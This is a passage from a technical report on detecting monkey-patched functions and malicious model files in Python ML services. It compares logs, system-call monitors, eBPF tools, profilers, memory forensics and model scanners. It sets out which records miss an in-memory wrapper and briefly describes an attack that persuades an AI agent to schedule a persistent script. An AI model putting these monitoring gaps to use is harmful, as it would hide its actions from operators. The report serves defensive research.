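4. The model writes a summary of the cleaned text.
5. The process sends the summary to the user and writes a line in its log.

Suppose some code in the process has replaced `textprep.clean` with a harmless wrapper. The wrapper adds one to a counter in memory, calls the original function and returns its result. The service looks up `clean` through the module, so step 3 runs the wrapper for every request.

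| Record | At the moment of the patch | During a later request |
|---|---|---|
| Application log | Nothing | The usual line for a successful request |
| Performance trace | Nothing | The usual step, with almost the same duration |
| File-integrity check | Library files match the known good copies | The files still match |
| System-call monitor | Nothing from the assignment | The usual network and logging calls, nothing from the counter |

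An application log contains only what its developers chose to record. Here they log the time, the address and whether the request succeeded, and the wrapper affects none of these.

A performance trace records how long each step of a request took. The service starts a timer before it calls `clean` and stops it afterwards, so the recorded time includes the wrapper. But adding one to a number takes far less than a millisecond, and the time needed to clean a document varies by more than that. An operator would have a better chance of noticing a wrapper that did something slow, such as waiting for a reply from another computer.

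The file-integrity check won't detect the patch itself, because it compares the library's files with good copies and the patch didn't change any of them. It might still find the file that delivered the patch, such as a new startup hook. The operating system's controls on executable files don't help detect the patch, because the kernel treats Python files as ordinary data, as Dower explains in PEP 578.

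The system-call monitor records nothing unusual because the patch and the counter change only the process's own memory. Python sometimes makes system calls to get more memory, but it does that in normal work too.

A more detailed application log could expose some other wrappers. If the service saved each document before and after cleaning, an engineer could run the saved originals through a clean copy of the library and compare the results. This would catch a wrapper that altered the text, though not one that only counted requests. The service would also have to keep users' documents, which many companies would rather not do.

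### When the wrapper writes a file or opens a connection

Suppose the wrapper also saves its count to a file. The process now has to make system calls to open the file and write to it, so the monitor has something to record. A simplified entry might look like this:

```text
12:00:03.125  python3  process 4127  thread 4131  open  /var/tmp/count.txt
```

The entry correctly records that process 4127 opened the file. But it doesn't include the name of the Python function that opened it, or show that this function had replaced another. It also doesn't identify the user's request. An operator might reasonably assume that the service's developers had added a cache.

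Dower calls this problem "limited context". A system monitor can record an action without showing the events that led to it. In this example, the monitor links the write to the right process, but an operator who concludes that it came from the service's normal code is wrong.

If the wrapper sends its count to another computer, the monitor likewise records the connection and its destination, but the connection belongs to a service that uses the network all day. Dower notes that firewall controls typically depend on process names or general facts such as the current user. The wrapper runs under the service's process name and user account, so a rule that lets the service use the network also lets the wrapper use it.

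A list of permitted destinations is more useful, but the connection may still look routine if the wrapper contacts a cloud storage company that the service already uses.

The time and thread number can sometimes connect a system call to a request. This works well if each thread handles one request at a time. But many Python web services switch between requests within a single thread, so several requests may be in progress when the thread opens the file.

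Machine-learning libraries also make logs harder to interpret because they make many system calls of their own. Ali and Case found that a single call to PyTorch's loading function can generate thousands of system calls from PyTorch itself, the graphics-card software and other packages. At the kernel level, these look the same as calls that come from the model file. For example, a process may read `/etc/hosts` to look up a network address and then connect to a server to download weights. A simple rule could mistake this for a process reading a sensitive file and sending it to an attacker.

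Some monitors, by contrast, record nothing. Dower gives the example of a company that records each use of `curl`, a program for fetching web pages. Python can fetch a page without starting `curl`, so the company would have no record of the fetch. Recording network connections avoids this gap.

An action is even harder to trace to its cause when another program carries it out later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an AI agent, a program that lets a language model take actions on a computer. The attacker persuades the agent to write a script and schedule it to run every hour. The agent may already have exited when the system's scheduler runs the script. An application log has the original conversation but not the connection the script later makes. A system monitor can record that connection, and some monitors can trace the script back to the agent's process,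 but not to the particular conversation.

AgentLoupe deals with this by reading the agent's messages as they pass through the encryption library. It gives each exchange with the model a label, then copies the label to the processes, files and network connections that the exchange affects. When the scheduler later opens the script, AgentLoupe can recover the label from the file. Bao and colleagues traced two staged attacks this way. The tool slowed three ordinary tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. They haven't measured how often it attaches a label wrongly or misses a link.

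A similar label could show which request caused our wrapper to write its file. It wouldn't reveal the wrapper, because the wrapper and the original `clean` function run in the same thread during the same request and would have the same label.

### Monitoring tools that patch functions

Many tools get better context by running inside the process, often by monkey patching it. One example is OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project for collecting traces, measurements and logs. According to its *Python zero-code instrumentation*, the Python agent "primarily uses monkey patching" to collect data from libraries. The setup command adds tracing code for each installed package it supports, so an operator who installs the agent on a service that uses the web framework Flask will get a patched Flask.

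OpenTelemetry's *Demystifying Automatic Instrumentation* shows how such a wrapper works. The wrapper records the time before and after calling the original function and reports the difference, which is nearly the same as what our request counter does. Some tracing tools also add an identifier to outgoing requests so that the next service can continue the trace, so even a replacement that modifies network traffic may be legitimate.

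If a tracing tool and a counter both wrap `clean`, the time recorded in the trace depends on which wrapped it first. If the tracing tool was first, the counter wraps the tracing wrapper, and the trace times only the original function. If the counter was first, the trace includes the counter's time too. In both cases the trace normally still shows a step called `clean`. But if the tracing tool was first and a later replacement never calls the function it replaced, the step disappears from the trace. The disappearance of a step that normally appears in every request is therefore worth investigating.

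Security tools use the same technique. Runtime application self-protection (RASP) puts a security monitor inside the application it protects. An article on Anquanke, a Chinese security site, compares several ways to build one for Python and rates monkey patching the most versatile, because a wrapper can record or block a call and the method works on many versions of Python. One of its examples uses `sitecustomize.py` to wrap a function that makes web requests. The backdoor in LiteLLM 1.107.0 also used a file of that name, so neither the startup hook nor the patch would be enough to distinguish an attack from a security product.

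Ali and Case's ModelShield also replaces the functions that load and run models, so that it can connect system calls to a model's activity.

*PyRASP* (Bidou, 2024) describes a security tool for Python web applications that uses the official extension points in Flask, Django and FastAPI instead of patches. These extension points let a developer register code to run before and after each request. This approach avoids many of the compatibility problems of patching, but the tool still runs inside the process it protects.

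### What a monitor gains and risks inside the process

A monitor inside the process can record the function that made a call, the arguments it received and the chain of functions that led to it. Li, Li and Lin (2023) argue in *Low-level RASP* that this context usually makes RASP better than web firewalls and host monitors during the emergency response to a new vulnerability. In our example, an audit hook could save the chain of Python calls when the wrapper opened its file. The entry would include the wrapper's name, which the system-call monitor couldn't supply.

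An in-process tool also works with the request after the framework has decoded it. Bidou says this protects PyRASP from attackers who encode a request so that a firewall interprets it differently from the application. To look for attempted system commands, PyRASP finds words that follow a command separator and checks whether they are the names of programs installed on the machine.

The tool can then block the request before the application acts on it. PyRASP logs the request's source, the suspicious text, its location in the request and the action taken. These details are much more useful to an investigator than a record that `python3` opened a connection.

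However, these checks don't necessarily detect monkey patches. Bidou reports 99.4% accuracy for PyRASP's detector of SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input changes a database query. That figure concerns hostile requests, and there may be none for PyRASP to examine if a compromised package patches the service at startup. PyRASP also searches replies for sensitive data, which might catch a wrapper that leaked such data in a recognisable format.

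The main weakness of an in-process monitor is that Python has no boundary to protect it from an attacker's code running in the same process. The monitor may work perfectly against an attacker who is still trying to get in, but an operator should trust its records less once the attacker's code is running.

Patches can also cause problems without an attacker. The Anquanke article warns that they may make a service less stable. According to OpenTelemetry, a wrapper can slow down a function that runs very often, can miss calls made before the tool loads, and may break when the library changes. These are good reasons to test a monitoring tool with each new version of an important library. Audit hooks can block operations as well as record events, so the Anquanke article is wrong to favour patches on the grounds that hooks can only record.

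In 2003, Garfinkel and Rosenblum's *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* described the same trade-off for whole computers. A monitor on the computer can observe its software in detail but is easy to attack, while a monitor on the network is safer but can observe little of what happens inside the computer. They proposed running the computer as a virtual machine and examining it from the software that runs the virtual machine. Investigators can do something similar for Python by copying the process's memory and comparing the functions in it with known good versions.

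### What tools outside the process can recover

On Linux, many monitors outside the service use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. A tool can use it to record system calls without adding Python code to the service. Before running each program, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't access memory improperly. *AgentSight* (2025), a paper on monitoring AI agents, gives this check as a reason to use eBPF in production.

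Besides its patching tool, OpenTelemetry has one that uses eBPF. It can trace a Python service's web requests, database queries and calls to AI providers without a restart, even when the traffic is encrypted. According to OpenTelemetry, however, the tool can't always recover application-specific details. It might record that our summariser contacted another server during a request, but it wouldn't normally show that a replacement for `clean` had made the connection.

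An ordinary system profiler, which records the functions a program spends its time in, has a similar limitation. According to Python's guide to the Linux profiler `perf`, the profiler normally shows only functions written in C. Python uses the same C function to run the instructions of every Python function, so the wrapper and the original would appear under one name. Python 3.12 added an optional mode that shows the Python names. In this mode, the interpreter runs a small piece of extra code before each Python function and gives the profiler the name of the function that code belongs to, so the names come from inside the process.

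Python 3.15 includes a profiler, Tachyon, that can show which functions a service is running from outside the service's process. Python's *profiling.sampling* describes how Tachyon reads the chain of active functions directly from another process's memory. By default it takes about 10,000 samples a second for 10 seconds, and it doesn't pause the service.

Tachyon could show our wrapper even though the counter takes almost no time, because the wrapper stays active until the original function finishes. If the service cleans 20 documents a second and each takes two milliseconds, the wrapper is active for 0.4 seconds of a 10-second profile and should appear in about 4,000 of the 100,000 samples. If cleaning each document took only five microseconds, the expected number would fall to 10, and with less traffic Tachyon could miss the wrapper.

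Tachyon samples only the main thread unless the operator asks for all of them, and many services handle requests in other threads. It also needs to run the same minor version of Python as the service. The profile gives the wrapper's name and file, but an engineer still has to recognise that the wrapper doesn't belong there. Comparing the profile with one from a clean copy of the service would make the extra function easier to notice.

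Records made inside a process may become easier to link with those made outside it. In March 2026, OpenTelemetry released an early version of a common format for profiles, in which a sample can carry the identifier of the request being traced. It was still working on ways for code inside a process to share this information with eBPF tools, and advised against using the format for critical production work.

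Outside tools need considerable privileges. OpenTelemetry's eBPF tool requires administrator rights or a set of specific Linux privileges, and Tachyon needs permission to read the service's memory. The operator should give these rights to a separate monitoring account, not to the service, and protect that account carefully, because anyone who took it over might be able to read users' documents from memory.

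### Which records to keep outside

Operators should collect a record outside the serving process if they'll need to trust it after an attacker has run code there. Each of these records has gaps:

| Record | Where to collect it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and replies | A proxy in front of the service | How the service changed the text in between |
| Files opened, programs started and connections made | The host's kernel | The Python function and, often, the request |
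| Network destinations and amounts of data | A firewall on another machine | The reason for the connection and, usually, its contents |
| Library files and startup hooks | A checking program that doesn't use the service's Python | Changes made only in memory |

Application logs and traces have to be created inside the process because only the process has the details they contain. The operator can send copies to another system as soon as the service writes them. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency, includes storing audit records on a physically different system from the one they describe. This helps prevent someone who compromises the service from changing its old records, but it doesn't make entries reliable if the process writes them after it has been compromised.

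System-call records need the same treatment. The kernel protects them from an ordinary process, but an attacker who gains administrator rights on the machine may be able to reach any copies stored on it.

Operators can recover some of the missing context by comparing records. NIST recommends analysing audit records together with other monitoring data, which requires accurate clocks and sufficiently precise timestamps. A proxy can also give each request an identifier, which the service includes in its logs and traces.

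In our example, the proxy might record a request at 12:00:03.120, and the kernel might record a connection from the service five milliseconds later. If the trace contains a matching database call, the operator probably has nothing to investigate. If it contains no outgoing call, the operator has a reason to look further, even though the system-call record looked normal on its own. Some mismatches will be harmless, because services also make background connections to upload their own traces or refresh credentials. The operator needs a record of normal operation to know which background connections to expect.

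## Tests of tools that detect malicious models

Several research groups have built dynamic analysis tools, which load a suspect model on a test machine and classify it by the system calls it makes. Static scanners inspect the file without loading it, usually by searching for the names of risky functions. *Models Are Codes* (2024), a study of malicious models on public hubs, points out that these scanners don't analyse the code that actually runs, so they can miss attacks and flag harmless files.

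Published scores for both kinds of tool vary widely, even on the same files. Much of the variation arises because studies define "malicious" differently.

### An early tracer and its false alarms

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) traced 12,973 model files from Hugging Face as they loaded. The study's tool, which later papers call ModelTracer, recorded Python calls and system calls. It flagged any file whose trace contained one of a few suspicious operations, such as opening a network socket, starting a program or changing a file's permissions.

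The tool flagged 86 files. The researchers examined them by hand and found that 14 were malicious and 72 (84%) were false alarms. All 72 false alarms occurred because the process had opened a socket on the machine's own internal address and closed it at once, probably to test whether networking worked.

Those 72 files were only about 0.6% of the harmless ones, but most of the flags were still wrong because malicious files were so rare.

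ModelTracer also missed 40 of 84 malicious files in a later test reported in *PickleBall*, largely because it didn't treat reading or writing files as suspicious.

### How ModelShield works

ModelTracer had no way of telling whether a system call came from the model or from a library that happened to be loading at the time. ModelShield, the monitoring tool that Ali and Case built, tries to solve this problem by linking each system call to an operation on the model:

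1. It works out the model's file format and prepares a made-up input, such as a random image for a vision model.
2. It replaces the framework's loading functions, such as `torch.load`, with wrappers. Once the model has loaded, it also wraps the methods that run it.
3. When a wrapped function starts, the wrapper writes a tag into a table in the kernel. The tag identifies the operation and whether the model is loading or running.
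4. Small programs in the kernel record each system call and add the tag of the thread that made it. If that thread starts another thread or process, the tag is copied to it.
5. ModelShield compares the recorded sequences with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour, treating loading and running separately.

One pattern describes the theft of a login key, in which a process opens the key file, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data. To match, the process must read from the file it opened and send the data over the connection it made. A library that reads a system file and separately downloads weights shouldn't match.

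Most of ModelShield's patterns require a harmful result. If a model reads a sensitive file and does nothing with it, ModelShield will usually let it pass. This reduces false alarms, but some attacks go undetected.

ModelShield is slower than static scanners because it runs every model. Its median time was 12.3 seconds per model, compared with less than 2.5 seconds for each of the static scanners that Ali and Case tested. One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,900 models a day.

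### Results on a shared collection

Ali and Case tested ModelShield on the 252 benign and 84 malicious files that PickleBall's developers had collected. They ran four static scanners and another dynamic tool, DynaHug, on the same files. The table also includes two of their other tests, on 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face and on 29 published variants of attacks designed to evade scanners.

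| Tool | Malicious files found (of 84) | Benign files flagged (of 252) | Hugging Face models found (of 41) | Evasion variants found (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 (29%) | 9 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 (56%) | 14 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 (80%) | 18 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 (93%) | 19 |
| DynaHug | 84 | 252 | At most 5 | Not tested |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 | 29 |

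ModelShield was the only tool with no false alarms, but it found just 56% of the malicious files. Its 37 misses had several causes:

- In 23 cases the payload ran but did nothing harmful. Sixteen of these files only printed text, and four wrote a harmless file.
- Nine payloads couldn't run in the test environment. Five needed Python packages that weren't installed, and four needed Windows.
- Four payloads failed before doing anything, for example because of a syntax error.
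- One file contained no payload and had been labelled malicious by mistake.

After Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield detected those five files too, which raised its score to 52 of 84, or 62%.

Ali and Case say that none of the misses was a classification error, because ModelShield recognised every malicious sequence it recorded. That is a fair description of the classifier, but operators may still be at risk, because a payload that fails on the test machine for lack of a package may work on a server that has it.

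The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 252 files is a small sample. A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of benign models would still have about an 8% chance of raising no false alarms in this test. The same tool would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a scan of 105,000 models. Ali and Case don't give a false-alarm count for their own scan of that size.

### RE-MOAT's lists of allowed actions

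*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents RE-MOAT, a tool that has a list of the actions a framework normally performs in each phase of a model's life, such as loading or inference, and reports anything else. It uses no descriptions of attacks.

While PyTorch loads a model, for example, the process is allowed to read files from the Python installation and the model's folder, write to PyTorch's temporary files, print text, check the time and change its own state. It must not open a network connection or start another program. The list of allowed actions is longer for Keras, partly because Keras runs a small program that identifies the operating system.

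To make these lists, the researchers ran 600 benign models they had generated themselves and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. An analyst then checked each new kind of action, which took between 10 minutes and three hours. The finished lists contain 27 different entries and cover five combinations of framework and phase. Such short lists can work for models because the framework determines most of what happens during loading, and thousands of models share the same framework. They would not work for software in general, because behaviour that is normal for one program may be very strange for another.

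RE-MOAT also imports the necessary libraries before it starts recording, so it doesn't attribute their startup activity to the model. For one harmless file, this avoided a false alarm that ModelTracer had raised because an indirectly imported library opened a socket.

The researchers tested RE-MOAT on 31 proof-of-concept attacks. These used known vulnerabilities in Keras and PyTorch, a Keras flaw that wasn't yet public, and ordinary TensorFlow features that an attacker can misuse. The researchers fixed RE-MOAT's lists before they built the attacks, and it detected all 31. This is good evidence that it can detect attacks that gain entry in unfamiliar ways. But the attacks had only four different goals, all of which involved obvious activity such as writing files or contacting a server.

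In a larger test, RE-MOAT examined 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and flagged 23, all of them malicious. This is much stronger evidence of a low false-alarm rate than ModelShield's test on 252 benign files. But it doesn't show how many attacks RE-MOAT missed, because the researchers inspected only the files it flagged. They also left out 10,815 files that needed additional packages, and they tested only the loading phase, although 19 of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found acted only when the model ran.

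### How labels change the scores

RE-MOAT made no errors on PickleBall's collection either, at least by its developers' definition of malicious. ModelShield found only 56% of the malicious files in nearly the same collection. Most of the difference comes from how the two studies treated harmless payloads and files that couldn't run.

PickleBall's developers labelled a file malicious if it called functions that a model has no reason to call, so a file that prints a greeting can count as malicious. They chose this definition because their loader is meant to stop such calls. Digregorio and colleagues counted a file as malicious only if it could compromise the computer. Ali and Case kept PickleBall's labels when they calculated ModelShield's score.

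| Type of file | ModelShield test | RE-MOAT test |
|---|---|---|
| Only prints text | Malicious, missed | Relabelled as benign |
| Writes a harmless file | Malicious, missed | Malicious, detected |
| Needs extra packages | Malicious, missed until they were installed | Packages installed in advance, detected |
| Needs Windows | Four files, all missed | Three files left out |
| Labelled malicious by mistake | Counted as a miss | Relabelled as benign |

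Digregorio and colleagues relabelled one file that PickleBall's developers had mislabelled and 21 others whose payloads were harmless or couldn't work. RE-MOAT detected all 59 files that were still labelled malicious. The researchers also published the result with the original labels for the 21 files, and in that test RE-MOAT missed 21 of the 80 files labelled malicious, a detection rate of 74%.

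The same labels would raise ModelShield's score to about 80% (47 of the remaining 59 files), or 88% with the missing packages installed. RE-MOAT would still score higher, partly because it reports any unexpected file that a model writes, whereas ModelShield ignores those that look harmless.

Relabelling also affects the results of tools that block harmless payloads. PickleBall's false alarms rose from 52 to 73 in this comparison, although it blocked the same files.

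Both definitions are reasonable. A file that prints a greeting does no damage, so it shouldn't count towards an estimate of how much malware is circulating. But an operator deciding whether to load it would still want a warning, because the file runs code that has nothing to do with the model, and its author could replace the greeting with harmful code in the next version.

Results can also depend on how testers run a tool. Fickling found only two of the 84 malicious files when Ali and Case used it as a static scanner, partly because it couldn't read PyTorch's archive format. Digregorio and colleagues used an earlier version and reported no misses. Fickling can also check files as they load, so the two groups may have tested different features.

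### DynaHug's conflicting results

DynaHug's two sets of results differ even more. In *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (2026), Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun trained the tool on popular models for a particular task, such as text generation. DynaHug counts how often each system call occurs while a model loads and flags models with unusual counts. In their main test, it found 2,011 of 2,025 malicious models and wrongly flagged one of 2,025 benign ones. When Ali and Case ran it on PickleBall's collection, it flagged all 336 files.

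Ali and Case's explanation is that the classifier they used was trained on text-generation models, so it treated models for other tasks as abnormal. The test machine may also have affected the results. Nambiar and colleagues note that traces vary with the environment, so they ran every model in the same kind of container. In another of Ali and Case's tests, DynaHug gave every file the same confidence score, including a benign PyTorch model. This suggests that the counts on their machine differed so much from those in training that the classifier could not distinguish between files.

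The original result is also weaker than it looks. Only 25 of the 2,025 malicious models were real examples. The researchers made the other 2,000 by inserting 84 payloads into ordinary models. They also seem to have used some of the malicious files both to choose the classifier's settings and to test it.

At least one of the inserted payloads only printed a message, which should barely change the number of system calls. DynaHug still flagged every model in that half of the test, so it may have been detecting a side effect of the insertion. The researchers could check this by inserting a payload that does nothing into benign models in the same way.

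Nambiar and colleagues also gave the system-call records to GPT-5.2, a general-purpose language model from 2025, with a few examples of what to look for. It found 1,804 of the 2,025 malicious models and raised 12 false alarms. Newer language models would probably do better, although using them to read long records for every upload could be expensive.

### The malicious models on Hugging Face

Most of the 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's scan of 145,000 seem to have been security tests. The names of 31 of them contain "bypass" or "poc" (short for "proof of concept"), and 35 had no recorded downloads when ModelShield found them.

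One of the two that Ali and Case classed as real malware had 108 downloads in three days, during which none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of their report. Twenty-nine of the 41 were still available in September 2026.

Ali and Case used another language model, GPT-5.5, to review the records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed as benign. This review identified one malicious model, which is counted among the 41, and led them to add the 195th pattern to ModelShield.

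The static scanners' scores on these models, from 29% for ModelScan to 93% for ModelAudit, therefore need careful interpretation. ModelShield scored 100% because the list consists of models that it found, with help in one case. Many of the files also seem to have been made to get past static scanners, and several have "modelscan-bypass" in their names. ModelScan found 89% of the malicious files in PickleBall's collection, so its 29% here mostly reflects how well it detects files made to evade it.

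ModelShield detected all 29 evasion variants, while the static scanners detected between 9 and 19. But 25 of the variants carried the same payload, which read a private login key. They differed in how they hid the payload from a scanner, which makes little difference to a tool that detects the payload when it runs. The test therefore shows that ModelShield can detect payloads disguised in the file, but not how well it would detect an attacker who disguised the payload's behaviour.

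Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August 2026. It scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, including two that they classed as real malware. ModelShield found one of those two within an hour of its upload, but the model already had 126 downloads.

### Why most warnings are false

Ali and Case used the four static scanners to look for attacks that ModelShield had missed. The scanners flagged 565 of the 10,000 models in the sample, but only 8 of those 565 (about 1.4%) proved malicious, so a reviewer would have to clear about 70 harmless models for each malicious one.

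The scanners wrongly flagged 557 of the 9,992 other models, or 5.6%. Only 8 of the 10,000 models were known to be malicious, so most of the warnings were false. For even half of them to be correct, the scanners could have wrongly flagged at most 8 models, or 0.08%.

Test collections can hide this problem because a large share of their files are malicious. A quarter of PickleBall's collection is malicious. PickleScan correctly flagged 79 of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 16 benign ones, so 83% of its warnings were right. The calculation below applies the same detection and false-alarm rates to a collection like the Hugging Face sample.

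| | PickleBall's collection | 10,000 models, 8 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious models flagged | 79 of 84 | About 7.5 of 8 |
| Benign models flagged | 16 of 252 | About 634 of 9,992 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 83% | About 1.2% |

PickleScan is equally accurate in both columns. Only the proportion of malicious models has changed.

ModelShield detected five of the eight confirmed models. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before their payloads could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing else. With only eight models, this result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

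The sample may also have contained more than eight malicious models, because nobody inspected the thousands that no scanner had flagged. If the sample was typical of the full Hugging Face scan, about 84 of the 105,000 models scanned would have been malicious, roughly twice as many as ModelShield found.

Ali and Case recommend using static and dynamic tools together. Running ModelShield on only the 565 flagged models would take less than three hours, compared with about two days for all 10,000. However, an operator who relied on ModelShield to clear the false alarms would also clear the three malicious models it missed. Reviewing every static warning by hand would avoid this, but would mean examining hundreds of harmless models.

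The size of this problem depends on how many models an organization scans. Hugging Face would need a large team to review 5.6% of its uploads. A company that adopts 50 new models a year would expect about three false alarms, which an engineer could investigate.

### What these tests can show about patches

If a model file only added a call counter in memory, a test might record no suspicious system calls, and ModelShield would have nothing to match against its patterns. RE-MOAT would probably pass the file too, because its lists allow a process to change its own state freely. DynaHug would count almost the same system calls as it would without the counter.

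A static scanner might do better here, because the file has to contain instructions for applying the patch, and these may use a function the scanner flags. The warning wouldn't identify the patch, though, and harmless files often use the same functions. All 16 of ModelScan's false alarms in PickleBall's collection came from a common Python function for looking up an attribute.

A replacement function that sent prompts to another computer would be easier to detect, but only if the test called it. ModelShield's trial run doesn't include the web framework, database code or other parts of the customer's service, so a patch to one of those might never run during the test.

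The studies' threat models also leave out important kinds of patch. Digregorio and colleagues exclude attacks on a model's predictions and assume that the framework itself is trustworthy, so their finding of no errors doesn't cover a file that makes a model give false medical advice, as Sleepy Pickle did.

Ali and Case assume that the attacker doesn't already have the administrator or kernel access needed to tamper with the framework or ModelShield. But Python code can change a framework in its own process without special access. ModelShield's wrappers are in the same process as the model's code, so that code could interfere with them too. The kernel would still record system calls, but ModelShield might have more trouble linking them to the right operation.

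None of these studies directly tested whether a tool could detect a monkey patch. The closest test was one of RE-MOAT's proofs of concept, in which a model wrote a Python file that programs would import in place of a well-known library. ModelShield also has a pattern for this kind of attack. In both cases, the tool detects a file being written to disk, which a monkey patch doesn't require.

Casey and colleagues found three real files that changed Python's memory. Each opened a web browser and then removed an entry from `sys.modules`, the table of loaded modules. ModelTracer flagged them because they used `exec`, which runs text as Python code, not because they changed the table.

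A direct test of whether a tool can detect monkey patching would be easy to run safely. Researchers could make two copies of a model that load in the same way, except that one adds a counter to a library function. A tool that can detect the patch would flag only the patched copy. ModelShield and RE-MOAT would probably pass both.

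## Finding replaced functions in memory

A wrapper that only counts calls makes no system calls, so a system-call monitor has nothing to record. But the wrapper and the module dictionary that refers to it are both objects in the process's memory. An investigator can take a memory snapshot, a copy of that memory at one moment, and check which function each library name refers to.

*Memory Analysis of the Python Runtime Environment* (Ali, Case and Ahmed, 2025) describes a set of plugins for Volatility 3, an open-source program for examining memory snapshots. The plugins reconstruct Python modules, classes, functions and call stacks from raw memory, which is much of the difficult work in finding replaced functions. Ali and colleagues built them to analyse malware written in Python and didn't test them on a patched library.

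### How the plugins find a function

A snapshot is billions of bytes without labels, so the plugins need a fixed starting point:

1. They locate `_PyRuntime`, a variable in which CPython keeps its main records. On Linux, the interpreter's file gives its position in a table of symbols. On Windows, Python's main library file has a similar table.
2. From `_PyRuntime` they reach the garbage collector, the part of Python that frees memory the program no longer needs. The collector keeps linked lists of objects, in which each entry contains the address of the next.
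3. They follow the list of long-lived objects to the `sys` module, which Python creates at startup and keeps until the program ends.
4. Through `sys` they find the loaded modules, including `__main__`, which represents the program's main file. They then examine the modules that this file imports.
5. Each module's dictionary leads to its classes and functions. Each function leads to its code object, and the plugins translate the compiled instructions there into a readable list.

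Another plugin starts from the process's threads. Each thread has a chain of frames, which are records of the function calls in progress. The plugin reads the function's name, file and line number from each frame, and can also recover the values of local variables. If a wrapper is running when the snapshot is taken, it should appear in this chain.

### Extraction accuracy and detection accuracy

Ali and colleagues ran four open-source malware programs on virtual machines with 4 GB of memory and Python 3.8.10. BTC-Clipper replaces cryptocurrency addresses on the clipboard with the attacker's. Python-Ransomware and GonnaCry encrypt a victim's files, and PythonRAT lets an attacker control a computer remotely. The plugins recovered the attacker's wallet address, several encryption keys and the functions that recorded keystrokes. Average times ranged from 2.6 to 19.6 seconds per plugin, which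 the paper gives as about 3 to 19.

The plugin that recovers a program's objects scored 100% for extraction accuracy on all four samples. The researchers calculated this score by dividing the number of objects the plugin recovered by the number of modules, functions, classes and variables in the malware's source code, and capped it at 100%.

| Malware | Objects in the source code | Objects recovered |
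|---|---|---|
| BTC-Clipper | 24 | 27 |
| Python-Ransomware | 30 | 40 |
| GonnaCry | 24 | 27 |
| PythonRAT | 28 | 29 |

The researchers attribute the extra objects to things such as modules that the program loaded while it ran. But the score compares only totals, so the plugin could have missed several of the 30 objects in Python-Ransomware's source code and still scored 100% because it found so many others. Nothing in the paper suggests this happened.

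The plugins list what is in memory and leave the investigator to decide whether any of it is malicious, so the results don't measure detection accuracy, which is how often a tool makes that decision correctly. The results don't give a false-alarm rate either, because the researchers knew beforehand that all four programs were malware and included no benign ones. If a service had 40 legitimate wrappers and one malicious one, a perfect extraction would give the investigator 41 replaced functions to examine.

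The same distinction applies to the group's newer plugins, MEM-SBOM, which list the packages a Python process has loaded. *What You See Is Not What You Execute* (Ali, Case and Ahmed, 2026) again reports 100% extraction accuracy, this time on 51 applications. Some of these were machine-learning platforms, according to a conference talk about the method, *Post-Incident Runtime SBOM Generation from Python Memory* (Ali and Case, 2026).

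MEM-SBOM also searches the garbage collector's lists and other areas of memory for modules missing from the table of loaded modules. This could help with files like the three that Casey and colleagues found, which removed an entry from that table. A list of packages might lead an investigator to the one that made a patch, but it wouldn't show which functions that package replaced.

### Fields that could expose a patch

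Suppose a module called `helper` contains the `counting_mean` wrapper and has assigned it to `statistics.mean`. The table shows what an investigator should find when following `statistics.mean` in a snapshot. The last column covers a different patch, in which `helper` leaves the original function in place but gives it a new code object.

| Field | Original function | Name rebound to the wrapper | Code object replaced |
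|---|---|---|---|
| Function's own name | `mean` | `counting_mean` | `mean` |
| Home module | `statistics` | `helper` | `statistics` |
| Source file in its global names | `statistics.py` | `helper.py` | `statistics.py` |
| File named in its code object | `statistics.py` | `helper.py` | `helper.py` |
| Instructions | Original | Different | Different |

The third row works because the dictionary in which a function looks up global names usually includes the path of its module's source file.

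Ali and colleagues recovered all these fields, but they used them to describe the malware's own functions. It is reasonable to infer from their method that the fields would also expose a replaced library function. There is a precedent in Objective-C, where the counterpart of monkey patching is method swizzling. Ali and colleagues cite Volatility plugins from 2016, by Case and Richard, that look for suspicious swizzling.

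The third row is more reliable than the first two. Programmers often write wrappers with Python's standard `functools.wraps`, which copies the original function's name and module name to the wrapper, so the first two rows would look normal. It doesn't change where the wrapper looks up global names, so the third row would still show `helper.py`.

A mismatch can also occur when nobody has replaced a function. In recent versions of Python, the `statistics` module imports the function `namedtuple` from `collections`, so `statistics.namedtuple` refers to a function whose home module is `collections`. Large libraries routinely do this to offer functions from many files under one name.

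Two functions can have the same instructions but behave differently. For example, one that checks whether `score > 0.5` can have the same instructions as one that checks whether `score > 0.9`, because Python stores the number separately in the code object. An investigator therefore also has to compare these constants, the functions' default arguments and any variables they have kept from an enclosing function.

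### Comparing the service with a clean copy

The odd entry for `statistics.namedtuple` would appear in any healthy process, so an investigator can rule it out by comparing the service with a clean copy. Nobody in the studies described here has tested such a comparison on a model server, but it could work like this:

1. Build a second copy of the service on a clean machine, with the same versions of Python and every library, from packages that someone has checked.
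2. Start it with the same settings and monitoring tools, then send it typical requests so that it loads the same modules.
3. In both processes, go through every module and class and list each name that refers to a function. Record the function's home module and source file, with a hash of its instructions, constants and default arguments. Do the same for the model object itself, because a patch can affect a single object.
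4. Match the entries by name. Memory addresses are no use for this because they usually change each time a process starts.
5. Investigate any name that has different entries in the two lists or appears in only one of them.

For the call counter, the lists would differ at `statistics.mean`, and the entry from the suspect process would point to `helper.py`.

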